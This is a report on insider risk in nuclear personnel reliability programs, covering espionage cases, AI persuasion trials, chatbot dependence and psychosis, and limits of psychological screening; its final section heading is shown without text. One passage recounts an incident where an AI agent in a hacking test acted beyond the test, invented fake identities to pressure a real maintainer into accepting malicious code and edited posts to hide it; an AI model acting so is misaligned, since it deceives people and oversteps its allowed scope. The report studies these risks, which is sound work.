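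The correspondent's identity is not publicly known. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Air Force Employee Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy*, a prosecutor refers to an "unknown online personality" whose motives Slater should have suspected after years in the military. She may have been a Russian intelligence officer, but the Justice Department has not said so. She could also have been a scammer, or a real Ukrainian who wanted news of the war. Slater probably did not know who was receiving the secrets he knowingly gave away.

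The indictment doesn't say whether Slater was in PRP. If he had been, and a certifying official had interviewed him in January 2022, the official would have met a retired lieutenant colonel with a valid clearance and recent security training. The indictment mentions no debt, drinking, criminal record, grievance or political motive, and no payment from the correspondent. Even if the official had learned that Slater used a dating site, doing so was lawful and common, and would not have concerned the Air Force unless it led to something else.

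The clearance rules fit Slater's case better, if anything, than they would fit most grooming, because the woman said she lived in Ukraine and so the guideline on foreign influence applied to her from the start. But the government would have had to learn about her from Slater, and he had little reason to mention her once he had started telling her secrets.

His colleagues would also have had trouble noticing. Teixeira's superiors had caught him taking notes on intelligence unrelated to his job, but Slater seems to have passed on what he heard in briefings he was supposed to attend, where paying attention would have looked normal.

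The time available was short in every case where the dates are public. The table compares Slater with the three Indian cases. The entries for Kurulkar and the wing commander are based on police allegations.

| Person | Known contact | What was on record beforehand | How the case came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slater | February–April 2022; secrets passed by late March | Army career, Top Secret clearance, security training | Not public |
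| Agarwal | Ended with his arrest in 2018 | Good work reports, an award | Investigators learned of Facebook accounts run from Pakistan |
| Kurulkar | June 2022–February 2023; BrahMos discussed by October | Head of a government laboratory | DRDO received information about contact with an operative |
| Wing commander | January–April 2026 | Serving officer | Not clear |

Neither the questionnaire PRP requires every five years nor continuous vetting is likely to detect a private friendship that turns into a crime within two months. Slater's access to the classified workspace ended in April 2022, around the time the messages stopped. Someone may have noticed him quickly, or he may have left the job. If investigators caught him that fast, monitoring limited the damage, but only after Secret information had gone to a stranger.

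There may have been earlier signs that the public hasn't heard about. Because Slater pleaded guilty, there was no trial at which former colleagues might have described him, and investigators may know of loneliness, money trouble or previous indiscretions that are not in the indictment. The safest conclusion is that nothing in the public record would have justified refusing him the job or shows what a better screen should look for.

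Entry screening might still have helped if it had measured how readily people trust strangers or how they behave when lonely. But many honest officers would score badly on such a test, and Slater might have scored well.

In both Indian cases where the origin of the investigation is known, investigators seem to have started with the foreign contact and worked back to the employee. That approach works only if somebody is already watching the contact, which might be an account run from Pakistan. It would be much less useful against an AI system pursuing its own goals. Such a system could also write the messages itself. According to the indictment, the conversation that sent Slater to prison consisted of emails and online chat.

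## Experiments on how well AI persuades

David Slater gave away secrets in written conversations with one correspondent. Researchers could not ethically test whether an AI system can persuade a serving officer to do the same, but they have tested how well AI systems change people's opinions, raise money and get people to click on links. In the newest large trials, AI systems did better than champion debaters and professional fundraisers, but most of the effect on opinions wore off within months.

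### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 online participants, run between October 2025 and May 2026. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or a machine. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

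People who talked to a persuasive AI system ended up about 13 points closer to its position than the comparison group. The table shows how human persuaders did.

| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

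All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI system would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

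In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a British firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Participants who talked to the firm's canvassers gave about 7 pence more than the comparison group, and those who talked to the AI system gave about 21 pence more. The figure "three times as effective" is rough because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

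Earlier results were less dramatic. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies comparing messages written by AI systems and by people, and found practically no difference in how persuasive they were. The pooled studies were older and probably used weaker models. They may also have given AI less chance to use its speed, which mattered a great deal in the contest with the debaters.

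### What a percentage point means

An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved 13 points, or that 13 people in 100 went from complete disagreement to complete agreement while the other 87 didn't move. Real results fall somewhere in between, so the average doesn't show how many people changed their minds.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had them talk to an AI system that argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on average, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The average changes were similar in size, but 16 percent of people who heard the case against the theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case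 for it.

Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders. Someone who moved only from 45 to 55 on the scale would presumably count as having switched sides, so this result is less alarming than it sounds next to the 13-point figure.

For acts such as signing a petition, an effect of 20 points means about 20 extra signatures for every 100 people. With the £1 bonus, one point means an extra penny per person.

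### Politics, petitions and conspiracy theories

The largest trials of AI persuasion took place in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults discuss one of 707 political issues with an AI system. On average, the AI systems shifted people's views by 9.4 points compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

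What people do matters more for nuclear safety than what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions by entering a name and email address on a separate page. One petition, from the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, called for an end to the risk of nuclear war. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

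How well AI persuades depends heavily on the setting. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, comparing a conversation with the model to a set of cards that argued the same side. The model did much better than the cards on investment decisions, somewhat better on public policy and worst on health supplements, where one version strengthened people's beliefs less than the cards did. Results in India also differed from those in the two Western countries on most measures. Average results for British adults may therefore be a poor guide to how an Indian missile engineer would respond, and results on topics such as taxes may be a poor guide to conversations about secrets.

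The experiments on conspiracy beliefs come closest to radicalization. Costello and colleagues ran four of them with 3,996 Americans. Ordinary GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracies about as much as a version whose safeguards they had removed. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. This is encouraging, but the corrections came immediately and addressed claims already known to be false. An officer deceived over several months might have no such help. Because the researchers rightly corrected every participant immediately, they could not measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

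The last experiment also asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. Three of the four newer models raised belief by 16 to 23 points when arguing for the theory, but the share of people willing to post in its favor rose by only 4 to 9 points, which could have been due to chance. Participants seem to have kept their new beliefs largely to themselves, so an officer's colleagues might never hear of a change caused by an AI system. However, people may be less guarded when talking to a friend on a night shift than when writing a mock post to the whole internet.

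### Phishing and a week of friendship

Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 54 percent of recipients clicked a link in emails that AI had produced without human help. The click rate was the same for emails written by human experts and 12 percent for control emails.

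Grooming takes longer, and there is much less evidence about it. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) told 22 participants that they would chat with two people for a week, but one was an AI system that imitated the way people text. Participants trusted the AI more than the human, and 46 percent did what it asked, compared with 18 percent who did what the human asked. That is a difference of only about six people, so the exact figures deserve little weight. It is also unclear whether the human operators were good at making friends.

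Still, this trial resembles the approach to a nuclear officer more closely than any of the others. The participants thought they were talking to a person, the contact lasted for days, and the researchers measured whether people complied with a request. Gressel and colleagues also ran romance-scam conversations through three popular safety filters, which flagged none of them. They explain that friendly, supportive messages look harmless one at a time. A crewmate who glanced at such messages over an officer's shoulder would probably see nothing wrong either.

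### What makes AI persuasive

The best-supported explanation for why AI changes people's opinions is the amount of information it provides. In the contest with debaters, the AI system wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. In the 2025 trials, telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade.

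It is less clear why more claims work better. People may find one that convinces them, or they may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

Training for persuasion also makes a model's replies more persuasive. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind, and used it to choose among a dozen candidates. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, whose weights anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. An intelligence service could therefore use an open model and avoid the safeguards on the big companies' products.

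Personalizing messages by giving the model a participant's initial opinion, and sometimes details such as age and politics, added only 0.43 points on average. Akbulut and colleagues cite an earlier study that found larger gains from matching messages to a person's psychological profile, so it is still unclear how much personalization helps.

Making a model more persuasive often made it less accurate. Instructions to use facts made one version of GPT-4o more persuasive, but the share of its claims that fact-checking rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. Telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. Costello and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds. A newer model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to argue for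 the theories.

True claims can also mislead. In the first two conspiracy experiments, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in the conspiracy by about 11 points. An officer might check every fact his online friend sent him, find no errors, and still be misled.

Gemini did not need threats or emotional pressure to change people's minds. Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative tactics in 30 percent of its replies when they told it to use them, compared with 9 percent when they gave it only a hidden goal. The two versions usually changed about as many minds, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change. Officers trained to look out for pressure would therefore miss much of the persuasion that works.

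The explanation for AI's effect on actions is different from the one for its effect on opinions. In the petition trials, the fact-heavy approach was the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. All eight approaches the researchers tried raised signing by 16 to 24 points. The researchers suspect that the main difficulty is getting people to engage with the conversation at all.

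### From paid volunteers to nuclear officers

An argument from these trials to nuclear duty has to get past at least five differences.

The researchers paid participants who had agreed to talk, whereas a launch officer can close the window. Participants in the 2025 trials could also leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, and they stayed for seven on average. The assumption that the target is willing to talk fails for an unsolicited message, but it holds reasonably well for an officer who already chats every evening with an AI companion, or with a fake persona he likes.

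Nearly all the trials used short conversations, and the effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of their participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the charity experiment got a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, the researchers could not detect any extra giving by those who had talked to the AI system, relative to the comparison group. A two-point shift in opinion would hardly matter to a certifying official. One conversation with a persuasive chatbot is therefore a small risk to an officer's reliability, unless he acts on it soon afterwards.

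Most of the evidence concerns AI's effect on opinions, which was a poor guide to its effect on actions in the petition trials. AI increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause, so it seems better at getting sympathizers to act than at getting opponents to act. If the same is true at a missile base, an officer who already half agrees with an extremist movement would be more at risk of being persuaded to act for it than a loyal officer.

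Participants in these experiments risked little more than a pound, an email address or a poor choice of product. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested 2,012 people and found that 22 to 61 percent picked a sponsored book, depending on the experimental condition. Random choice would have given 20 percent. Copying a war plan is far more serious than choosing a book, and none of these experiments measured how quickly the effect shrinks as the stakes rise. This is the strongest reason to doubt that the results carry over to recruitment, where the officer knows he could go to prison. The objection is weaker for grooming, because a request for a patrol date or a comment on the captain may seem as trivial as a request to sign a petition.

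Finally, the participants had nothing pulling them the other way, such as an oath, training against manipulation or colleagues whose lives depended on them. The conspiracy experiments deliberately chose theories that people were unsure about. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) argues that a few conversations are unlikely to change strongly held views, and that researchers may need long studies to test this. That is sensible, but none of these trials tested it on people's sense of duty. People who started out disagreeing with the AI system moved further than average in 2025, by 15.2 points compared with 9.4, but they had more room to move. Disagreement with a tax policy is also much weaker than a commitment to protect nuclear secrets.

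The trials also paired strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust. A friend in the same crew might therefore do better than a champion debater at talking an officer out of a bad idea, if the officer mentioned it.

### Long contact and a chosen target

A skeptic could reasonably reply to these reassurances that an adversary could talk to an officer for months instead of 14 minutes, and could concentrate on officers who respond instead of random volunteers. The experiments have barely tested either possibility.

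The romance trial tested only a week of contact. The paper on the debater contest recommends that future work test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes some of the data needed, a collection of conversations in which people discussed the same topic with the same AI model over four weeks. If each conversation only renewed a fading effect, an officer's views would drift until the contact stopped and then largely recover, but if the effects compounded, the officer's views might not recover.

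The small gain from tailoring is only somewhat reassuring about chosen targets, because the models in those trials were given just a person's age, politics and opinion on one issue. A friend of six months might know about a failing marriage or a grudge against a commander, and the trials provide little evidence of how persuasive an AI system could be with that kind of information.

Averages are also the wrong measure for an adversary who needs only one officer. If a campaign completely changed the mind of one person in 1,000 and had no effect on the rest, the average shift would be at most a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale, too small for any of these trials to detect. At that rate, a campaign that reached all 10,603 people in PRP at the end of 2016 would win over about ten. The rate is hypothetical, and the real one could be zero. To estimate the real rate, researchers would have to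 study the rare people whose views change most and find out whether a human manipulator would have won them over anyway.

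## Long-running contact with chatbots

Most trials of AI persuasion tested a single conversation, whereas grooming takes weeks or months. Evidence about chatbot use over such periods comes from a month-long trial, AI companies' counts of troubled users, psychiatrists' case reports and a British criminal case.

### A month of daily use

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers were from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, compulsive use of the chatbot and emotional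 dependence on it, meaning distress at being without it and a feeling of needing it.

By the end of the trial, participants were on average very slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out that holidays or the time of year caused both changes.

The people who talked to ChatGPT for longest each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. But participants decided how long to talk, so the trial can't show that heavy use caused the dependence. Someone whose marriage broke down in the second week, for example, might have felt lonelier and talked more because of it.

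Most participants were not very dependent. After the first week the average score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The average participant talked for just over five minutes a day, hardly more than the researchers had asked for, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour. The trial therefore provides little evidence about an officer who spends whole evenings with an AI companion.

Discussing personal topics with a chatbot left people slightly lonelier, but less dependent on it, than choosing their own topics did. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with greater dependence, possibly because these users were starting to rely on the chatbot for decisions. If so, an officer who asked a chatbot for practical advice every night could come to depend on it without confiding in it. He would be unlikely to think of this as a relationship, let alone report it.

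The trial may understate the dependence that a hostile operator could produce, because ChatGPT often steered people towards others. According to the researchers' automated classifiers, about 23 percent of its text messages reminded participants of the value of human connection, and about 15 percent suggested social activities. Someone grooming an officer would probably try to separate him from his friends. The researchers also did not test whether dependent people were more willing to do what the chatbot asked, which a groomer would need to know.

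### What the companies count

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 percent may be unusually attached to the chatbot, for example at the expense of their relationships or obligations. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer calculated that these shares came to 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

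OpenAI warns that, because such conversations are so rare, small changes in how it measures them could change the figures considerably. Its system also flags some conversations wrongly, because a stricter system would miss too many real cases.

If all 10,603 people in PRP at the end of 2016 had used ChatGPT every week and resembled its other users, about 7 would have shown signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and about 16 would have shown signs of unusual attachment to it. The first number should be lower in practice because PRP's medical review keeps out some people who are already ill. Isolated postings might raise the second.

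Newer figures measure how the models respond, not how many users are in trouble. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, says OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, a model linked to several suicides and at least 13 lawsuits. OpenAI claims that GPT-4o's successor, GPT-5, was more than two-thirds less sycophantic, meaning less prone to agree with users too readily. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI's newer models followed safety policies in about 99 percent of responses, compared with 86 percent for an earlier model. Outside researchers also found improvements. The changes should help an officer who uses ChatGPT, but they do not protect him from a fake persona whose operator uses a different model.

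Researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto looked for similar problems in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. About one in 1,300 had the potential to distort the user's sense of reality, and one in 6,000 had the potential to distort the user's actions, according to Futurism's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens*. The article overstates the finding when it says these conversations "led to" distortion, since the researchers did not find out what happened to the users afterwards.

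They did find that users rated the potentially harmful conversations more favorably than others. This weakens a safeguard that depends on people reporting their own problems, since few officers would report a conversation that left them feeling better.

### Delusions that grew in conversation

Psychiatrists have begun to publish accounts of patients whose delusions involved a chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who arrived at an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behavior. The chatbot's replies seemed to have reinforced his delusions and contradicted medical advice, although a substance had brought on the manic episode.

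*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. It wrote, falsely, that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its replies about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, a fast pulse and total insomnia, so physical illness may have played a part. Her parents learned what the chatbot had written only when they took away her phone.

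In other cases the illness came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a "mission" when he began spending most evenings alone with an AI system. After six weeks of medication he had improved only a little, and his parents had noticed he was becoming more secretive.

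The patient most like a nuclear officer is a 30-year-old software developer in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, which uses her case to illustrate a possible link between dependence on chatbots and psychosis. She had been successful at work and had no history of psychiatric problems or drug misuse, so a PRP medical review would probably have cleared her. Then she developed paranoid delusions and insomnia, and her work suffered. She had been under several kinds of stress, so it is hard to say how much the chatbot contributed.

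Reported cases often follow a similar course, according to the review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*. People first use a chatbot for practical tasks, then for personal questions, and its agreement strengthens beliefs that gradually detach them from reality. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) suggest that a chatbot's flattery and false statements do most harm to people who are already vulnerable. The evidence is too limited to confirm either account. Another review, *The Parallel Consultation*, concludes that existing reports cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

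That review also mentions patients who disclosed that they used a chatbot but not what they had told it. A certifying official would face the same difficulty in an interview, since an officer could truthfully say that he talks to a chatbot in the evenings and leave out anything important he had told it.

PRP is fairly well suited to detecting outright psychosis, because a person who stops sleeping and hears voices usually alarms the people around him, and medical staff must report conditions that could affect reliability. A person who has one false belief but otherwise sounds sane would be harder to spot. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) mentions a father of three who became convinced that he had discovered a major threat to Canada's national security. A warning officer with a similar belief would think it his duty to act on it. If he reported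 the threat through the proper channels, his superiors would at least find out what he believed.

### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer stopped Jaswant Singh Chail, a masked 19-year-old with a loaded crossbow, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. Fortune (2023) reported that he had told nobody about the plan except "Sarai", an AI companion he had created on the app Replika.

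Chail wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which British troops fired on a crowd of Indians. He also believed he was a Sith Lord, a villain from the *Star Wars* films. The judge set out the chronology in Hilliard (2023), *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*. Chail told a psychiatrist that he had conceived the plan in early 2021, and in his journal he traced it to his schooldays. He bought the crossbow on November 9 and joined Replika on December 2.

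The chatbot, Sarai, did not give him the idea. Gizmodo reports the prosecution's claim that he decided to act only after sharing his thoughts with Sarai, but that is hard to reconcile with his buying a crossbow more than three weeks before he created the chatbot. The conversations may still have strengthened his resolve.

He and Sarai exchanged more than 5,000 messages in just over three weeks, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. That is more than 200 a day, compared with about 11 a day for the average participant in the four-week trial.

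Only some of the chatbot's replies encouraged him. On December 5 he told it that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. Six days later he said he would probably die fulfilling his purpose, and it replied that his purpose was to live. When he asked whether he was mad or delusional, it said it did not think so. On December 22 he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that he could. On Christmas Eve it said it would never let him die, but agreed that they would be united in death.

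The judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence, some of it conflicting. Dr Brown, who was treating Chail at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, thought Chail had been lonely, depressed and suicidal, which made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement. He had experienced what he called angels since primary school and came to believe that Sarai was one of them. He told Brown that the prospect of being with Sarai after death had been quite a big part of his motivation.

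But he told the police that he had surrendered partly because he remembered the chatbot telling him that his purpose was to live. He had reason to stress his change of heart to investigators, so this may not be the whole truth. Still, the chatbot may have contributed both to his going to Windsor and to his surrender there.

The judge concluded that Chail had lost touch with reality and become "psychotic", and sentenced him to nine years. DailyAI's *Jaswant Singh Chail is sentenced to nine years in prison* (2023) reports that he also received five years on extended license and began his sentence in a psychiatric hospital. Because Chail was very ill, his conversations are a poor guide to how a chatbot would affect a healthy officer.

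Chail's case is more useful as an example of what other people can miss. In early 2021 he applied to the Royal Marines, the Royal Navy, the Army and the Ministry of Defence Police, which guards British nuclear weapons sites. He wrote in his journal that he chose the Grenadier Guards to get closer to his target. He had no criminal record. The police force rejected him and he withdrew his military applications, so the case does not show whether vetting would have stopped him.

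When he left for Windsor, he told his family he was going to start training with the Marines. In the months before, he had often cried and felt hopeless, and the Army had raised concerns about his liver. If he had been in PRP, his low mood might have led a colleague or doctor to speak up, and he would have been suspended immediately if suicidal behavior was suspected. His plan was clear from the chat log, which nobody else saw.

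### Invented identities in a British test

Chail brought his own plan to the chatbot, whereas an AI system pursuing its own goals would have to approach an officer and deceive him without anyone telling it to. The closest public evidence of this comes from a test that went wrong at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

In July 2026 the institute was testing how well AI agents, systems that work through a task over many steps, could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations outside the simulation, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of those runs must have involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, about a fifth of that model's 43 runs, and the tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

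In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the test. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. After someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also sent messages and files to other people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

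Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but deception was one of the methods it found for solving its assigned challenge. Unprompted manipulation by an AI system is now less speculative, because the agent used the basic technique of a fake persona campaign on a real person, inventing several people to back up the same story.

But the incident falls well short of grooming. It lasted from July 25 to 28, and the agent pressed for a single approval rather than trying to build someone's trust. The testers also gave the agent its goal. An agent working on an ordinary task would approach a nuclear officer only if it needed something he controlled.

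The test conditions were also unusual because the testers had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behavior is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that its actions were affecting the real world.

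The maintainer's refusal is encouraging, but reviewing code from strangers was part of the maintainer's job, and the code was there to inspect. An officer with a new online friend has only the friend's word, and may not realize there is anything to check. Even in the maintainer's case, the institute regarded the margin between failure and success as sometimes narrow.

### Official chatbots and private ones

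The US military now encourages its staff to use AI at work. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a site that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models for unclassified tasks, starting with Google's Gemini. Many of the staff certified for nuclear duty can presumably use it too.

The Pentagon can monitor what people do on its systems, which makes an official chatbot safer in one respect than a private one but also gives officers a reason not to discuss a failing marriage with it. An officer who gets used to asking the official chatbot about reports and schedules may turn to a private one on his own phone for everything else. Marlynn Wei, a psychiatrist whom Mills Rodrigo interviewed, calls this gradual shift from practical to personal conversation "relational drift".

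PRP largely leaves it to officers to decide whether to report chatbot conversations they have on private phones. An officer has to report a conversation only if he thinks it could affect his reliability, and one who treats a chatbot as a harmless convenience would have no reason to think so.

The Pentagon could require people on nuclear duty to declare their chatbot use, but the answers would be nearly useless. About 52 percent of Americans use an AI chatbot every week, according to a survey that Mills Rodrigo cites. At that rate, a program the size of PRP in 2016 would produce about 5,500 declarations. These would show officials who used a chatbot, but not who had started to believe what it said.

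## Psychological tests and the prediction of who can be manipulated

A psychological test of how easily a person can be persuaded might reveal more than a declaration of chatbot use, but PRP does not give every candidate a psychological test. Researchers have looked for the traits of persuadable people among scam victims, people who fall for phishing emails, extremists and people who talk to AI systems. They have found some, but the relationships are mostly weak.

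### Disorder, impulsiveness and extremism

Clinical questionnaires are designed to detect mental disorder. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, one of the most widely used, consists of several hundred true-or-false statements. Psychologists compare a person's answers with those of patients who have conditions such as depression or paranoia. Some of its scales also measure impulsiveness and disregard for rules. Such a test suits a program meant to keep unstable people away from weapons. But a launch officer who sleeps well, drinks little and likes people would pass it, and his friendliness might also make him more likely to answer a message from a stranger who wants to manipulate him.

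Tests of suggestibility come closer to measuring how easily someone can be manipulated. Psychologists use them mainly to judge how reliable a witness or suspect will be in a police interview. The examiner reads out a short story, asks leading questions about it and counts how many false details the person accepts. But giving way to an examiner's pressure is quite different from telling an online friend about a patrol because the conversation is pleasant.

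Research on extremists also suggests that mental illness is the wrong thing to look for. Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, combined 127 studies from democratic countries, most of which measured whether people supported or justified political violence. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, radical attitudes had a correlation of .00 with depression, .04 with anxiety, and −.02 with neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel distress.

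Impulsiveness was more strongly correlated with radical attitudes. The correlation was .25 for low self-control and .31 for thrill-seeking, which account for about 6 and 10 percent of the variation. Among the factors PRP already covers, a criminal record (.29) had a stronger correlation than drug use (.12) or alcohol use (.04), though PRP has other good reasons to be concerned about launch officers' drinking.

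Some of the strongest correlations come from measures that nearly restate the attitude they are meant to predict. People who felt a duty to obey the law were much less likely to approve of political violence (−.55). That would not help an official find someone whose attitude was only beginning to change.

Researchers surveyed 186 of the 206 samples only once, so the figures can't show whether a trait came before the radical views. The figures also mostly concern attitudes, and Wolfowicz and colleagues note that fewer than 1 percent of people with radical beliefs ever commit political violence. Even a test that perfectly identified sympathizers would be wrong about more than 99 percent of the people it flagged if officials used it to predict violence.

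### Scales of persuadability

The most direct attempt to measure susceptibility to manipulation is a questionnaire called Susceptibility to Persuasion–II. Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018), in *We will make you like our research*, built it from 54 questions on ten traits, including self-control, sensitivity to social pressure and "need for cognition", a liking for effortful thought. They tested it on 6,609 volunteers from a BBC website, who said which of ten common scams they had met in the past three years, how believable each had seemed, and whether they had replied or lost anything. Of all the volunteers, 42 percent had replied to at least one scam and 22 percent had lost something.

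The overall score correlated at about .25 with finding scams believable, so it explained 5 or 6 percent of the variation. The traits were worse at predicting who had replied. A statistical model of who had lost something looked much stronger, but mainly because it included whether the person had replied. People who had replied had nearly 12 times the odds of a loss, partly because losing money to a scammer usually requires replying.

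The volunteers could also report only scams they had recognized by the time of the survey. A victim who still believed the scammer was a friend would have reported nothing, and that is the person a nuclear screening program would most want to find.

*The Susceptibility to Persuasion Strategies Among Arab Muslims* uses a scale of 26 statements about the ways people can be influenced. People score as more susceptible if they agree with statements such as "I try to do everything I have promised to do" and "I am very inclined to listen to authority figures". Most commanders would want a launch officer to agree with both, so a screen based on this scale could reject people for qualities the job requires.

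Studies of personality and phishing contradict one another. *It's the deceiver and the receiver* reports that open and extraverted people were more easily fooled, while *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* reports that they handled phishing emails better. Some of the disagreement may come from researchers testing people with a single email. A study that used 50 emails found correlations between −.11 and .18, but it had only 58 participants, and most of the results could have been due to chance.

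*Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* also describes a study in which more neurotic people were less trusting and more likely to mistake genuine emails for phishing. Warning staff must believe true reports as well as doubt false ones, so a test that favored suspicious people might make deception harder but the warning system less reliable.

Personality does no better at predicting belief in conspiracy theories. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Psychological Research on Conspiracy Beliefs* pooled 13 studies of the "Big Five", the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality, and found no relationship distinguishable from zero. Reasoning ability may not help much either. In *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, scores on a short reasoning test explained about 1 percent of the variation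 in how strongly persuasive wording affected people, and the relationship disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors.

| Trait or score | What researchers tried to predict | Correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the Big Five traits | Belief in conspiracy theories | −.02 to .03 | Under 0.1% |
| Personality traits | Falling for phishing (58 people) | −.11 to .18 | Up to 3% |
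| Depression | Radical attitudes | .00 | 0% |
| Anxiety | Radical attitudes | .04 | 0.2% |
| Low self-control | Radical attitudes | .25 | 6% |
| Susceptibility to Persuasion–II | Finding scams believable | .25 | 6% |
| Thrill-seeking | Radical attitudes | .31 | 10% |

### Who is moved most by AI

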